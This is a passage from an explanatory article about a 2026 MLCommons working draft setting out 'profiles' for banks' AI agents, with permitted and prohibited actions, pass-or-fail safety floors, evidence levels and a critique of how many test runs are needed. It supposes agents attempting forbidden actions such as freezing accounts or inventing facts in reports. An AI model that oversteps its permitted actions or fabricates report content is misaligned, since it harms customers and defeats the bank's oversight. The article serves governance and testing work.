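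Mike Hsu, a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and his colleagues try to avoid this problem by narrowing the claim. Their September 2026 working draft, from a group convened by the nonprofit MLCommons, proposes a standard document for each agent a bank deploys. The draft is partly meant to fill a gap left in April 2026, when US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk.

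A profile specifies how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. The claim of reliability holds only within those limits. For example, an agent that helps investigate alerts about possible money laundering may read case files, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact the customer.

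Each profile also has floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions set before testing starts. The example agent must not attempt any prohibited action or invent any facts in a report. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the agent performs on average. The draft doesn't combine the other measures into one score either.

The evidence has three levels. At the lowest, the bank describes the agent from its own documents and tests nothing. At the middle level, the bank runs its own tests, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. If the four parts of the claim have different levels, the lowest applies to the whole claim. In the draft's examples, a profile lasts one month, or until there is a material change to the model, its tools or its controls.

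This design addresses several problems that clean runs leave open. Listing prohibited actions limits severity, the expiry date allows for updates, and separate profiles for shared platforms address faults that many agents share. Banks still have an incentive to describe their agents favorably, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, and the two lower levels rely on the bank's word or its own tests.

The draft gives no required success rate and doesn't say how many times to repeat a test when behavior varies or errors could be serious. Without the number of runs, readers can't judge how strong a result of "no prohibited action in testing" is. After 20 runs without a prohibited action, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 14%, while after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. The number of runs should depend on how serious a failure would be. The payments company, with its limit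 of one failure in 1,460 payments, would need a test of 4,373 different, realistic payments without a mistake, and would need to repeat it after every material change.
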